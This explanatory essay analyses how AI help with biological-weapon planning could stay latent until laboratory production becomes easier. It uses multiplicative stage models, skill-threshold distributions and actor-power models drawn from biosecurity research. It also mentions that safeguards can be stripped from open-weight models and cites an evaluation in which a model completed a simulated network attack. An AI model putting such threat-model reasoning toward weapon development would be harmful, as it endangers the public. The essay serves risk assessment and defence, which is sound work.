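# Misuse capability overhang: when weapons knowledge spreads before the means of production

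## What is a misuse capability overhang?

A misuse capability overhang exists when help towards building a weapon is available but has little effect for now, because the people who could use it lack something else they need. Biological weapons are the main example. Anyone with an internet connection can get useful answers to difficult biology questions from an AI model, but few people can do the laboratory work needed to turn an idea about a pathogen into a physical sample. The answers have little effect while that work stays hard. If it quickly became much easier for many people, the accumulated help would start to matter all at once.

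Each part of this picture has some support. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, several AI models did better than most human virologists on a test of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written with 57 expert virologists. Answering questions is different from doing the work, however, and in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a real laboratory, novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The work may also be getting easier. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) think that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for researchers and can shorten some of them from months to hours, may spread skills that have historically been a barrier to weapons development.

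### Stages, uplift and the binding stage

To carry out a biological attack, someone generally has to plan it, choose a design, produce the agent and deliver it, all without getting caught. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models the risk of attacks by individuals and very small groups using three barriers: identifying a virus that could cause an epidemic, having the skill to synthesise it, and running the operation. AI might lower any one of these barriers without lowering the others. Bengio and colleagues note that, in tests, AI models already help more with some stages of weapons development than with others.

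Researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in what a person can do with AI, compared with the same person using other tools such as the internet. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, describes an exercise in which students with no scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and obtained a worrying amount of planning information about pandemic pathogens. No second group looked for the same information with a search engine, so it is unclear how much of the result was uplift. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "uplift studies" among the field's priorities, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), controlled studies so far suggest that AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but larger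 studies need to confirm this.

Uplift at one stage may still do very little for the attack as a whole. The binding stage is the one that currently limits success most. Because the chances of getting through the stages roughly multiply, a chance near zero at that stage keeps the total near zero. A much better plan, for example, is almost useless to someone who would fail in the laboratory anyway. Latent uplift is uplift like this, at a stage that does not bind. It takes effect only when the binding stage becomes easier. The capability overhang is everyone's latent uplift combined.

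Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons, had trouble at more than one stage. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but, according to one account Sandbrink cites, misunderstood a basic fact about one of the agents the cult was considering. A chatbot could have corrected that mistake. With another agent, the scientist had the relevant written protocols but still could not carry out a laboratory step. It is not clear that more reading would have helped, although Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant that could troubleshoot the experiment might have.

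The know-how that the protocols left out is usually called tacit knowledge. It is hard to write down, and people mostly learn it through practice or from one another. AI may affect some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to reduce the need for "weak" tacit knowledge (small adjustments to a procedure that someone could put into words but hasn't) and "communal" tacit knowledge, which arises where several specialisms meet. AI would largely be unable to replace "somatic" tacit knowledge, such as the muscle memory of handling a pipette, until laboratory robots took over the handwork. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, is less cautious and expects AI tools to replace knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire in the near term. The disagreement is hard to settle by measurement, partly because, as experts told the Federation of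 American Scientists (2026), tacit knowledge makes uplift harder to quantify.

Tacit knowledge is only one part of production access, which is the skill, equipment, materials and services a person needs to turn a design into a physical product. These can partly substitute for each other, so someone who can pay a service to run an experiment needs less skill. The Belfer Center locates the risk in a combination of AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing, which are each useful alone and can together turn digital designs into physical outputs. This is also why Sandbrink favours safeguards at the boundary between the digital and the physical, above all screening orders for synthetic DNA.

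Knowledge diffusion, on the other side of that boundary, is the spread of planning and design knowledge to more people, either directly or through AI models they can consult. Someone who can get a competent answer from a model counts as having access to the knowledge, even if they haven't learned it. The concern here is mostly with language models, which in Sandbrink's analysis bring existing capabilities within reach of more people. Biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data to design things such as proteins, mainly increase the worst harm that an already skilled group could do. Both can contribute to an overhang, because people can have a plan or a design before they have the means to produce the weapon.

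### Capable actors and attackers

A capable actor is a person or group able to complete every stage, whether or not they intend to, while an attacker is someone who tries. The two groups differ enormously in size, but discussions of AI and weapons often conflate them. AI Frontiers argues that high barriers to entry have kept the number of people with dangerous knowledge small, and so kept the chances of misuse low. That is a plausible account of the past, but it doesn't establish how much misuse each additional person with that knowledge would add.

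Righetti's model estimates separately how many individuals could engineer viruses and what share of them would try. It puts the number who could at about 89,000 today, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. In a scenario where AI coaches people through both laboratory work and operations, the number rises to about 981,000. The model puts the share who would try in a given year at about 0.3 in a million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and lower among everyone else. The elevenfold rise in capable people raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The chance rises less than the number of capable people because most of the newcomers come from groups that Righetti assumes are less likely to try. All these figures rely heavily on judgement and have wide ranges.

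Intent may also change as capability does. Sandbrink suggests that if AI makes a laboratory feat look more achievable, more groups might attempt it, and that alone would raise the chance that one succeeds.

### Where the word "overhang" comes from

The word "overhang" entered discussions of AI through an argument about computer hardware. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular forecast that processing power to match the human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that the software for human-level AI would follow within two more decades, so such AI would probably exist before 2060. The forecast was weakest on software. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, observed that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally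 radical gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress depended on rare insights that more machines and researchers could not speed up.

If that is right, hardware keeps improving while everyone waits for the insight, and by the time the first human-level program arrives, computers are far better than it needs. Its builders can immediately run many copies of it, or run it very fast. This surplus is the "hardware overhang". If hardware were the obstacle instead, the first such program would need about all the computing power its builders could afford, and further growth would require better machines. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would probably be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual.

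Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used "computing overhang" in much the same sense in 2012, and AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page on AI forecasting, stays close to the original meaning. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses the term more loosely, for any situation where new algorithms can exploit existing computers far more efficiently than before. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

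More recently, people have applied the word to AI models themselves rather than to the computers. In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that the newly released GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" (quoted in Willison 2023). He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, and he concluded that nobody knew the full extent of its possible misuses. OpenAI now uses the phrase for unrealised benefit. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, and estimates that a heavy user draws on seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user of the same paid plan. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), also from OpenAI, compares what the tools can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from them.

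The hardware version is the most useful of these for understanding misuse. In both cases, one input accumulates while another remains the bottleneck, so timing matters. The stock of latent uplift would be modest if production became easy soon, but large if that happened late. Clark's version adds that the size of the stock may be unknown.

The analogy also fails in other ways. Copying software costs almost nothing, so one breakthrough could put a great many idle computers to work. Laboratory skill does not spread that easily, so a sudden jump in misuse would need some other way to reach many people at once. The owners of idle computers would also be eager to run the new software, whereas almost no one who became able to make a weapon would want to. Idle computers remain available, but people can lose access to knowledge they get through a company's AI model if the company blocks their questions.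 OpenAI's overhang differs too, because it shrinks as people learn to use their tools better, whereas practice with a chatbot would not close a misuse overhang while production stayed hard.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that years of gradual uplift could turn into a sudden rise in risk needs five things to be true.

1. **Spread:** Planning and design knowledge has reached many more people, directly or through AI models they can consult.
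2. **Binding production:** Most of these people still lack production access, and this is what stops them from being capable actors.
3. **Persistence:** The knowledge will still be available to them when production becomes easier.
4. **Speed:** The production barrier will fall faster than defences adapt.
5. **Simultaneity:** It will fall for many actors together.

If all five hold, the number of capable actors rises abruptly, even though no single advance in AI at that moment need be large.

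If weapons knowledge has not spread, there is no latent uplift for cheaper production to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an ongoing dispute relevant to this premise, over whether AI mainly makes people with existing expertise more efficient or enables novices. The second premise is that production is still a bottleneck. If it is not, the uplift is already having its effect, and the risk is present rather than latent.

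How long the overhang persists depends largely on how people access the models. A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, or withdraw it. It can't do either with downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to anyone, and users can remove the safeguards that came with the model. Researchers are working on countermeasures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes filters that keep weapons-relevant content out of training data, and methods for removing dangerous knowledge from open models so that nobody can easily train it back in.

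The premise about speed compares how quickly the production barrier falls with how quickly defences can be built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists possible defences including DNA screening, better disease surveillance, measures against indoor transmission and broad-spectrum antivirals, some of which would take years to build up. There might be enough time for them if the barrier fell over thirty years, but there might not be if it fell in two.

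The barrier must also fall for many actors at about the same time, which is a separate requirement from falling quickly for each of them. A skill that everyone must learn alone spreads only as fast as people can train. A new machine or commercial service can reach all its customers in the same year. This would be a shared barrier drop, a fall in difficulty that reaches many actors together. Cloud laboratories are an obvious candidate, though their operators can refuse customers.

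The argument depends on all five premises, so it can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are probably not independent. An advance in automation, for example, might make the barrier to production fall both quickly and for everyone. The argument can also fail only in part. If the barrier fell for different people at different times, just as many actors might eventually become capable, but their number would rise gradually, leaving more time to respond.

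Even if all five premises hold, they imply only that more actors would be capable of an attack. For attacks to follow, some of these new actors must also want to cause mass harm, act on that desire and escape detection. For an epidemic, the release must then take hold in the population, and Righetti puts the chance of that at about one in five per attack.

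## How can help with planning have little effect now and a large effect later?

The simplest model of an attack treats it as a chain of stages that must all succeed. The overall chance of success is then the product of the stage values:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each value is the chance of success at one stage, given success at the stages before it. The value for production, for example, is the chance that someone who already has a workable plan can make the agent, which may be very different from the chance for a random person. If the values are conditional in this way, the formula is exact, and any error in the result comes from errors in the values.

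Engineers have long made calculations like this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale example. That study broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined them. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) applies the same method to biological attacks, using six steps that run from forming the intent to releasing the agent. It rates the chance of success as high at the early steps, which involve ideas and data, and low at creating and testing the pathogen. AI may matter more if it helps with the physical steps, because a probability of 0.5 can at most double, while one of 0.001 can rise up to a thousandfold.

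People who say that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link have a different model in mind, in which the chance of success equals the lowest stage value:

P = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Economists use versions of both models for ordinary production. In Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, one bad step can ruin the whole product. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) follow this model and multiply the qualities of a worker's tasks to calculate output. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) instead assume that the scarcest input limits output, as in the weakest-link model.

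### A two-stage example

Suppose an attack has only two stages, knowledge and production. At first, an attacker has a 0.02 chance of finding a workable plan and, with a plan, a 0.001 chance of producing the weapon. AI then raises the chance of finding a plan to 0.4. Some years later, a new laboratory technology raises the chance of production to 0.1. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Situation | Chance of success, product model | Chance of success, weakest-link model |
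|---|---|---|
| Neither gain | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| Knowledge gain only | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Production gain only | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Both gains | 0.04 | 0.1 |

In the product model, the knowledge gain alone raises the probability of success by 0.00038, or about one extra success in every 2,600 attempts. The production gain raises it by 0.00198 without the knowledge gain, but by 0.0396 after it. The second increase is twenty times as large because the knowledge gain lets twenty times as many attempts reach the production stage with a workable plan.

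In the weakest-link model, the knowledge gain alone adds nothing because production still has the lowest value. The production gain alone adds 0.019, because knowledge then has the lowest value, at 0.02. When the knowledge gain is already in place, the production gain adds 0.099.

Both models produce an overhang, but they differ in how much latent uplift matters now. It has no effect in the weakest-link model until production becomes easier, whereas in the product model it has already made success twenty times more likely, though from a very low base. The weakest-link model also gives higher figures throughout, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so the chance of success in the product model can be no higher than the lowest stage value.

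The product model better fits what experts say about the real barriers. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed emphasised that no single technical step blocks every attempt today, and that removing one step would not make success certain. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop most attempts.

### Which gain caused the increase?

Over the whole example, the chance of success in the product model rises by 0.03998. The knowledge gain alone would raise it by 0.00038, and the production gain alone would raise it by 0.00198. The remaining 0.03762, or 94% of the increase, appears only when both gains are present. This interaction equals the rise in one stage value multiplied by the rise in the other (0.38 × 0.099). In the weakest-link model, the interaction is 0.08 of the total increase of 0.099, or 81%.

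This makes it hard to assign responsibility. If AI comes first, as in the example, the risk barely rises until the laboratory technology arrives, and a before-and-after comparison attributes 99% of the increase to the laboratory technology. If the laboratory technology had come first, the same kind of comparison would attribute 95% to AI, even though the technologies and the final risk are the same. Averaging over the two orders gives AI 48% and the laboratory technology 52%, but this is a convention for dividing responsibility and doesn't show what would have happened without one of them.

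Without AI's contribution, the final chance of success would be 0.002 instead of 0.04. Without the laboratory technology, it would be 0.0004. Neither is the sole cause of the increase, because preventing either one would prevent almost all of it.

Righetti found a similar interaction between the ability to make a virus and the willingness to try. The model's baseline is about 2,000 expected deaths a year. If 10% of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree could succeed in the laboratory, instead of 1%, the figure would stay below 10,000. If one in a million of them tried each year, instead of about one in 33 million, it would stay below 33,000. Both changes together would push it above 100,000. Well over half of that increase comes from the interaction, and Righetti warns that leaving out such effects may greatly underestimate the total risk.

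Forecasts of automation have the same problem. Gans and Goldfarb argue that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so indices that add up each task's exposure to AI can mispredict the effect on jobs. They conclude that the structure of the bottlenecks matters more than average exposure. David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), notes that workers benefit when machines make some steps more reliable, because the remaining human steps become more valuable. Similarly, when some barriers to making a weapon weaken, the remaining ones become more important to defend.

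### Why separate tests miss the effect

Before the laboratory technology arrives, researchers could run a trial in which 1,000 people attempt a harmless equivalent of the whole chain with AI and another 1,000 attempt it without. Under the product model, the expected number of successes is 0.4 with AI and 0.02 without. About two times in three, nobody in either group would succeed, and the researchers would find no effect. If they repeated the trial with the same AI model after production had become easier, the expected numbers would be 40 and 2.

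Testing the laboratory technology alone would be just as misleading. Among 1,000 people without AI, it would raise the expected number of successes from 0.02 to 2, far below the 40 expected if they also had AI.

A trial of the knowledge stage alone would easily detect the improvement, since about 400 people would reach a workable plan instead of 20. But it couldn't show how much those plans matter. Measuring the interaction directly would require results for all four situations in the table, and researchers can't run a trial with a technology that doesn't exist yet. They have to model the interaction using separate estimates for each stage.

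Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, make this criticism more generally. They argue that evaluating capabilities in isolation leaves out how AI, attackers and defences interact, which can make risk look smaller or larger than it is. In an overhang, it looks smaller. The opposite mistake would be to treat a twentyfold improvement in planning as a twentyfold increase in danger without saying how small the danger was to begin with.

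### Stages with more than one way through

So far each stage has had a single value, as if there were only one way through it. In practice, an attacker may have several ways to obtain an agent or to release it. If any one of them is enough, the stage fails only when every route fails. Its value is therefore one minus the product of the failure probabilities:

p(stage) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

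Here each r is the chance of success by one route. Three routes with a 10% chance each give a stage value of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An analyst who treated the stage as one step with a 10% chance would understate the risk from the whole chain by a factor of 2.7. Blocking one of the three routes would only lower the stage value to 19%.

A barrier can also fall because a new method appears. In the two-stage example, a new method with a 0.1 chance of success could raise the chance of success at production from 0.001 to 0.1, even if existing methods did not improve. Someone who monitored only the old methods would still estimate the chance at 0.001.

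The formula assumes that an attacker can try every route and that the routes fail independently. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) call this case OR in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and distinguish it from CHOICE, where the attacker can attempt only one route. Under CHOICE, three routes at 10% still give only a 10% chance of success. The chance is also 10% if a single missing skill would cause all three to fail. Extra routes therefore add most when attackers can make several attempts and the attempts would fail for different reasons.

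### The model applied to biological weapons

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to look for a common standard behind the danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. It defines biological risk as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, times the casualties from a successful attempt. It gives no numbers for attempts or casualties and concentrates on the chance of success.

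Anterola and colleagues describe a chain of six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. Information is the main barrier at ideation, and tacit knowledge is the main barrier at enhancement and formulation. The barriers at acquisition and delivery are largely physical, though screening and operational difficulties also matter. Anterola and colleagues multiply the stages' probabilities of success together, but use the alternative-routes formula for acquisition and delivery. They point out that a single small value for either stage would understate the chance of success when attackers can substitute one route for another.

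The low values at the physical and tacit stages offer some reassurance about uplift in planning. But Anterola and colleagues call this "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact", because they think the later barriers are already eroding. They cite AI systems that design gene-editing experiments for non-experts, and others that assist with laboratory work through smart glasses and robots. None of this work demonstrates a complete weapon, but it does suggest that the low values may not last. The monitoring also has a gap, because none of the tests they reviewed directly measures help with delivery.

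Their proposed threshold doesn't fit well with their own formula. It would apply once AI had raised the chance of success by a set factor, such as two, but only if the uplift were concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery. They want to exclude gains at the early stages because, they argue, these leave the chance of success unchanged. That would be true in a weakest-link model, but in a product model a twentyfold gain at ideation multiplies the chance of success by twenty, even if the result is still tiny. With this exclusion, the threshold would not count latent uplift until the production barrier had begun to fall.

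The stage values are structured expert opinion, because no historical data can settle them. Cybersecurity analysts can count breaches and run attacks on test networks, then correct their estimates. But Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, and the few recorded attempts differ too much to show how often such attacks get through each stage. Better methods of questioning experts can make the estimates more precise and put ranges around them, but can't make up for the lack of attacks to check them against. Trials of harmless laboratory tasks can inform the values for individual stages, though not for the chain as a whole.

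The cyber half of the same paper shows how large the errors might be. Anterola and colleagues took stage values for one type of attack from Barrett and colleagues. Each value is at least 0.5, but their product is only 0.084. In tests on a simulated company network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in six of ten attempts, a rate of 0.60. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since six successes in ten attempts imply a rate of at least about 0.26 with 95% confidence. The comparison is imperfect, because the stage values describe a ransomware attack and the simulation involved taking over a network, where different stages are hardest. But varying the two most doubtful values moves the product only between about 0.05 and 0.12. The paper leaves the discrepancy as an open question. An error of this size could go unnoticed in estimates for biological weapons.

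### Where the models can go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat the stages as independent. Suppose one team in ten can pass each of two stages. If success at one stage is unrelated to success at the other, one team in a hundred passes both. If the same teams pass both stages, the figure is one in ten, which is the weakest-link result. The true figure is probably in between, because good laboratory skills help at several stages. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. But accounting for every relationship is laborious, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs and one with ten parameters has 45.

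Anterola and colleagues try to avoid the problem by making each stage value conditional on the earlier stages and on the attacker's level of expertise. They acknowledge that it is unresolved whether experts' estimates capture these relationships. Another complication is that Barrett and colleagues model each stage of an attack as either succeeding or failing, so partial success doesn't count, even though an attacker might learn something from it that helps later.

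The conditional probability of success at a later stage can also change when AI helps more people through the early stages. In the two-stage example, the 2% of attempts that reached a workable plan without AI may have come from unusually skilled people. Suppose these attempts have a 0.1 chance of success at production once production becomes easier, while the 38% that need AI to get that far have only a 0.02 chance. The overall chance of success is then just under 0.01 instead of 0.04, so the overhang is much smaller. Anterola and colleagues make a similar allowance in their cyber model, where they assume that the most technically difficult attacks on well-defended organisations succeed 20% of the time for existing attackers and 1% of the time for the additional attempts that AI makes possible.

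The knowledge gain might improve production too, since an AI model that helps someone write a plan may also help them work out why an experiment failed. If it raised the production value from 0.001 to 0.05 straight away, the chance of success would be 0.02 before any new laboratory technology arrived. That technology would then only double the risk, because half of the danger would have come earlier. Demirer and colleagues describe a related effect in business. When AI already handles the surrounding steps, it can be worthwhile to let it handle a step that people do better. Gains at neighbouring stages can therefore make a difficult stage achievable sooner than assessing that stage alone would suggest.

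Production technology might instead make prior knowledge unnecessary. Suppose an automated service raised the production value to 0.1 and required so little expertise that, by itself, it also raised the knowledge value to 0.4. The chance of success would reach 0.04 whether or not AI had already spread planning knowledge. The overhang argument holds only if production becomes easier while planning knowledge remains useful and, without AI, scarce.

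Finally, another stage may become the binding one. If the example also had a delivery stage with a value of 0.01, every chance of success in the product model would fall by a factor of 100, leaving the final one at 0.0004. The production gain would still be worth twenty times as much after the knowledge gain as before it, but it would add much less risk in absolute terms. In the weakest-link model, the interaction would disappear. The production gain would raise the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01 with or without the knowledge gain, because delivery would keep it from going higher. The knowledge gain would remain latent until delivery also became easier.

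## When would many actors cross the threshold at once?

The two-stage example followed one attacker with fixed chances of success. In a population, skill varies widely, and only people above the level a stage requires can complete it. The number of such people can rise quickly even when the required level falls slowly.

Suppose that laboratory skill follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes traits such as adult height. Most people are near the average, and the standard deviation measures how far they typically are from it. If production requires skill at least four standard deviations above the average, about 32 people in a million have enough. Lowering the requirement to three standard deviations raises that number to 1,350, and lowering it to two raises it to 22,750. The two reductions are the same size, but the first adds about 1,320 people per million and the second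 adds 21,400.

Some of these people will also have a workable plan. The table uses the values from the earlier example, in which 2% of people have such a plan without AI and 40% have one with it. It also assumes that having a plan is unrelated to laboratory skill.

| Skill required (standard deviations above average) | People per million with the laboratory skill | Also have a plan, without AI | Also have a plan, with AI |
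|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.6 | 13 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 27 | 540 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 455 | 9,100 |

The same AI model adds about 12 capable people per million while the barrier is high, but more than 8,600 per million after the barrier has fallen by two standard deviations.

In this example, the number of capable people could rise quickly even if the barrier fell steadily. If the barrier fell by a tenth of a standard deviation each year, it would take twenty years to go from four to two, and about half of the people who became able to do the laboratory work would gain that ability in the last three years. Someone who tracked only the number of capable people might look for a breakthrough in those years, although the barrier was falling no faster than before.

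The number of people who cross in a given year depends on how fast the barrier is falling and how many people are just below it:

new crossings per year = population × density at the threshold × speed of the fall

Density here means the share of the population within each unit of skill. If the threshold falls from 4 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, only about 16 more people per million cross it, whereas a fall from 2 to 1.9 lets about 6,000 more per million across. Estimates of how quickly laboratory work is getting easier are therefore not enough to predict a surge.

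This result depends on the assumption that skill follows a bell curve. If skill were spread evenly between a lowest and a highest level, a steady fall in the barrier would steadily increase the number of people able to cross it. If people were clustered at certain skill levels, perhaps because many had taken similar courses, the number would rise quickly as the barrier passed each cluster and slowly afterwards. The far end of the curve matters most here, but it is hardest to measure because so few people are in it.

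### Shared drops and individual learning

If 1,000 people had a plan and were just short of the laboratory skill they needed, a new service that did the difficult work for them would be a shared barrier drop, and could make all of them capable in the year it opened. If each person instead had to learn the skill alone, and a tenth of those remaining managed it each year, it would take almost seven years for half of them to learn it.

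In practice, shared drops in the barrier overlap with individual learning. A new machine lowers the barrier only for people who buy it, so slow sales would spread the crossings out over time. An AI model that teaches laboratory skills becomes available to all its users on the day of its release, but they still have to practise, and many would give up.

Righetti estimates that most of the expected successes would come from the few people who persist longest. Of the people who put at least a month into such a project, the model assumes that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. Righetti also surveyed experts in the subject and forecasters with strong track records. The median respondent put the chance that someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering would succeed in the laboratory at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year.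 Righetti therefore attributes 63% of the expected successes to people who spend at least a year and 85% to people who spend at least six months.

These figures combine to an overall success rate of about 1%. If a tool gave everyone who lasted three months the 7% chance of success that people now reach after a year, the overall rate would rise to only about 2.2%, because two-thirds of people would still have given up before three months. To reach the 11% in Righetti's AI scenario, about a third of those who lasted three months would have to succeed. Faster learning alone would not achieve that, so the tool would also have to help many people who would now fail after a full year, or keep more people from giving up.

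### Do the people with knowledge already have the skill?

The overhang is smaller if the people with planning knowledge tend to have laboratory skill already. Suppose that in a population of one million, 100,000 people have planning knowledge and 20,000 have laboratory skill. If the two are unrelated, 2,000 people have both and 98,000 have only the knowledge. If 15,000 people have both, only 85,000 have just the knowledge. Removing the laboratory barrier entirely would leave 100,000 capable people in either case, but that would be a fiftyfold increase in the first case and less than a sevenfold increase in the second, because more people were already capable.

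The correlation between knowledge and skill also affects how much of a later increase is due to AI. In the bell-curve example, suppose the people with the most laboratory skill are always the best informed. When the barrier is at three standard deviations, all 1,350 skilled people per million are among the 20,000 who would have had a plan without AI, so AI adds nobody. At two standard deviations, AI adds 2,750 people, compared with about 8,600 if knowledge and skill are unrelated.

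However, this can reverse if the barrier falls far enough. With the barrier at one standard deviation, about 159,000 people per million have the laboratory skill, far more than the 20,000 who could plan without AI. AI then adds about 139,000 capable people if knowledge and skill are perfectly correlated, but only about 60,000 if they are unrelated. A very strong correlation therefore delays AI's contribution but can make it larger. With a moderate correlation, the effect depends on how far the barrier has fallen.

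People have traditionally learned what to make and how to make it through the same training, as virologists do. AI may weaken that link by giving knowledge of what to make to people with no training. Most of them would then be far below the laboratory threshold, so lowering it modestly would let few of them cross it.

Risk models differ in how they handle this relationship. In their model of cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues ignore correlation between stages and use the same stage values for every type of attacker. Righetti informally gives people who could succeed in the laboratory a higher chance of succeeding at the rest of the operation, because they are probably unusually able or persistent, but notes that this would be wrong if laboratory success were mostly luck.

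### When actors have very different resources

A hobbyist and a state weapons programme differ in more than skill. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models actors who differ in overall "power" and must complete a chain of independent steps. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are extremely common and each higher level is rarer by a constant factor. The chance of success at a step follows an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors nearly always fail, very strong ones nearly always succeed, and a moderate gain in power makes a large difference for those in between.

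A simplified version with three kinds of actor shows how these assumptions interact. Suppose there are a million weak actors with a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, 10,000 middling actors with a 40% chance, and 100 strong actors with a 95% chance. The table shows how many successes to expect if every actor tried once. The numbers are invented, and most real actors would not try at all.

| Steps in the chain | Weak actors | Middling actors | Strong actors |
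|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 16 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 256 | 81 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 90 |

With seven steps, the few strong actors account for most of the successes, because the weak actors' small disadvantage at each step compounds along the chain. Shortening the chain to two steps hardly helps the strong actors, since they were already likely to succeed. But it multiplies the weak actors' successes by 100,000, so that weak actors account for most of the successes.

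Sandberg and Nelson found this pattern. If a biological event occurred, the expected perpetrator would be a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly become more likely perpetrators as the number of necessary steps falls. They conclude that biosecurity should keep the steps difficult and hard to bypass. For an overhang, the model implies that a service that removed several steps would change which actors were capable, as well as speeding up existing programmes.

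Making a step easier helps an actor less than removing it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the chain to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. It judges that ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier and, citing Sandberg and Nelson, treats this as effectively shortening the chain. The size of the effect depends on how much easier the steps become. For a weak actor in the example above, doubling the chance of success at four steps would raise the overall chance sixteenfold, only a little more than removing a single step would. The paper's ratings are subjective judgements about which steps might become easier, so they don't establish an effect of even that size.

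### What if one step is much harder than the rest?

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on actors. Suppose the two-step chain above gains a third step, at which weak actors succeed once in a million tries, middling actors once in a thousand and strong actors half the time. The expected successes become 0.01 for weak actors, 1.6 for middling actors and 45 for strong actors. Strong actors again have the most expected successes, even though the other two steps are as easy as before.

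Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that such a step exists. A new biological agent must spread by itself to cause a global catastrophe, and Montague holds that nobody can calculate from its design whether it will, because spread depends mostly on the hosts and their surroundings, which are far more complex than the agent. A developer would therefore have to test how it spreads and repeat the tests after every design change, since even a small change can disrupt its ability to spread. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

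If so, individuals and very small groups are excluded, however good their laboratory skills, because only a deliberate and well-resourced programme could afford repeated testing. Montague thinks states mostly have easier ways to make war, so the most likely developers are ideological organisations large enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice, such as Aum Shinrikyo. Montague also thinks better AI would not change this, because developers would lack data about the real environment rather than understanding or computing power. Montague would therefore put less effort into controlling access to biotechnology, including screening DNA orders, and more into intelligence work to detect large testing programmes.

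This directly challenges the second premise of the overhang argument. If testing is the bottleneck, cheaper production would not be enough for actors to use their planning knowledge.

But Montague's argument covers less than its conclusion suggests. It applies to novel agents, and someone who copied a known one could rely on existing knowledge of how it spreads. Montague accepts this and replies that known agents are less dangerous because defenders know them too. That may rule out the worst catastrophes, but not an epidemic that kills tens of thousands of people. An attacker might also gamble on an untested agent, though Montague expects a truly novel one to fail, largely because most genetically altered organisms do badly in the wild. The argument for a very hard step is plausible, but the figure of tens of thousands or more does not come from measurements.

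Montague also overstates the disagreement with Sandberg and Nelson by saying they argued that small actors pose most of the danger. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, small actors pose most of the danger only when the chain of steps is short or the steps are easy. The dispute is about whether the real chain meets either condition.

### Righetti's three groups

Righetti's model puts numbers on a narrower case, in which individuals or groups of up to five people make a known virus and cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. It multiplies six parameters:

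expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

Operational success means overcoming the obstacles outside a laboratory trial, such as obtaining materials, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. Escalation is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Montague's concern enters the model at this step, where about one release in five succeeds instead of nearly all of them failing.

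The model estimates the first four parameters separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. It counts only people who could afford the equipment.

| | Biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
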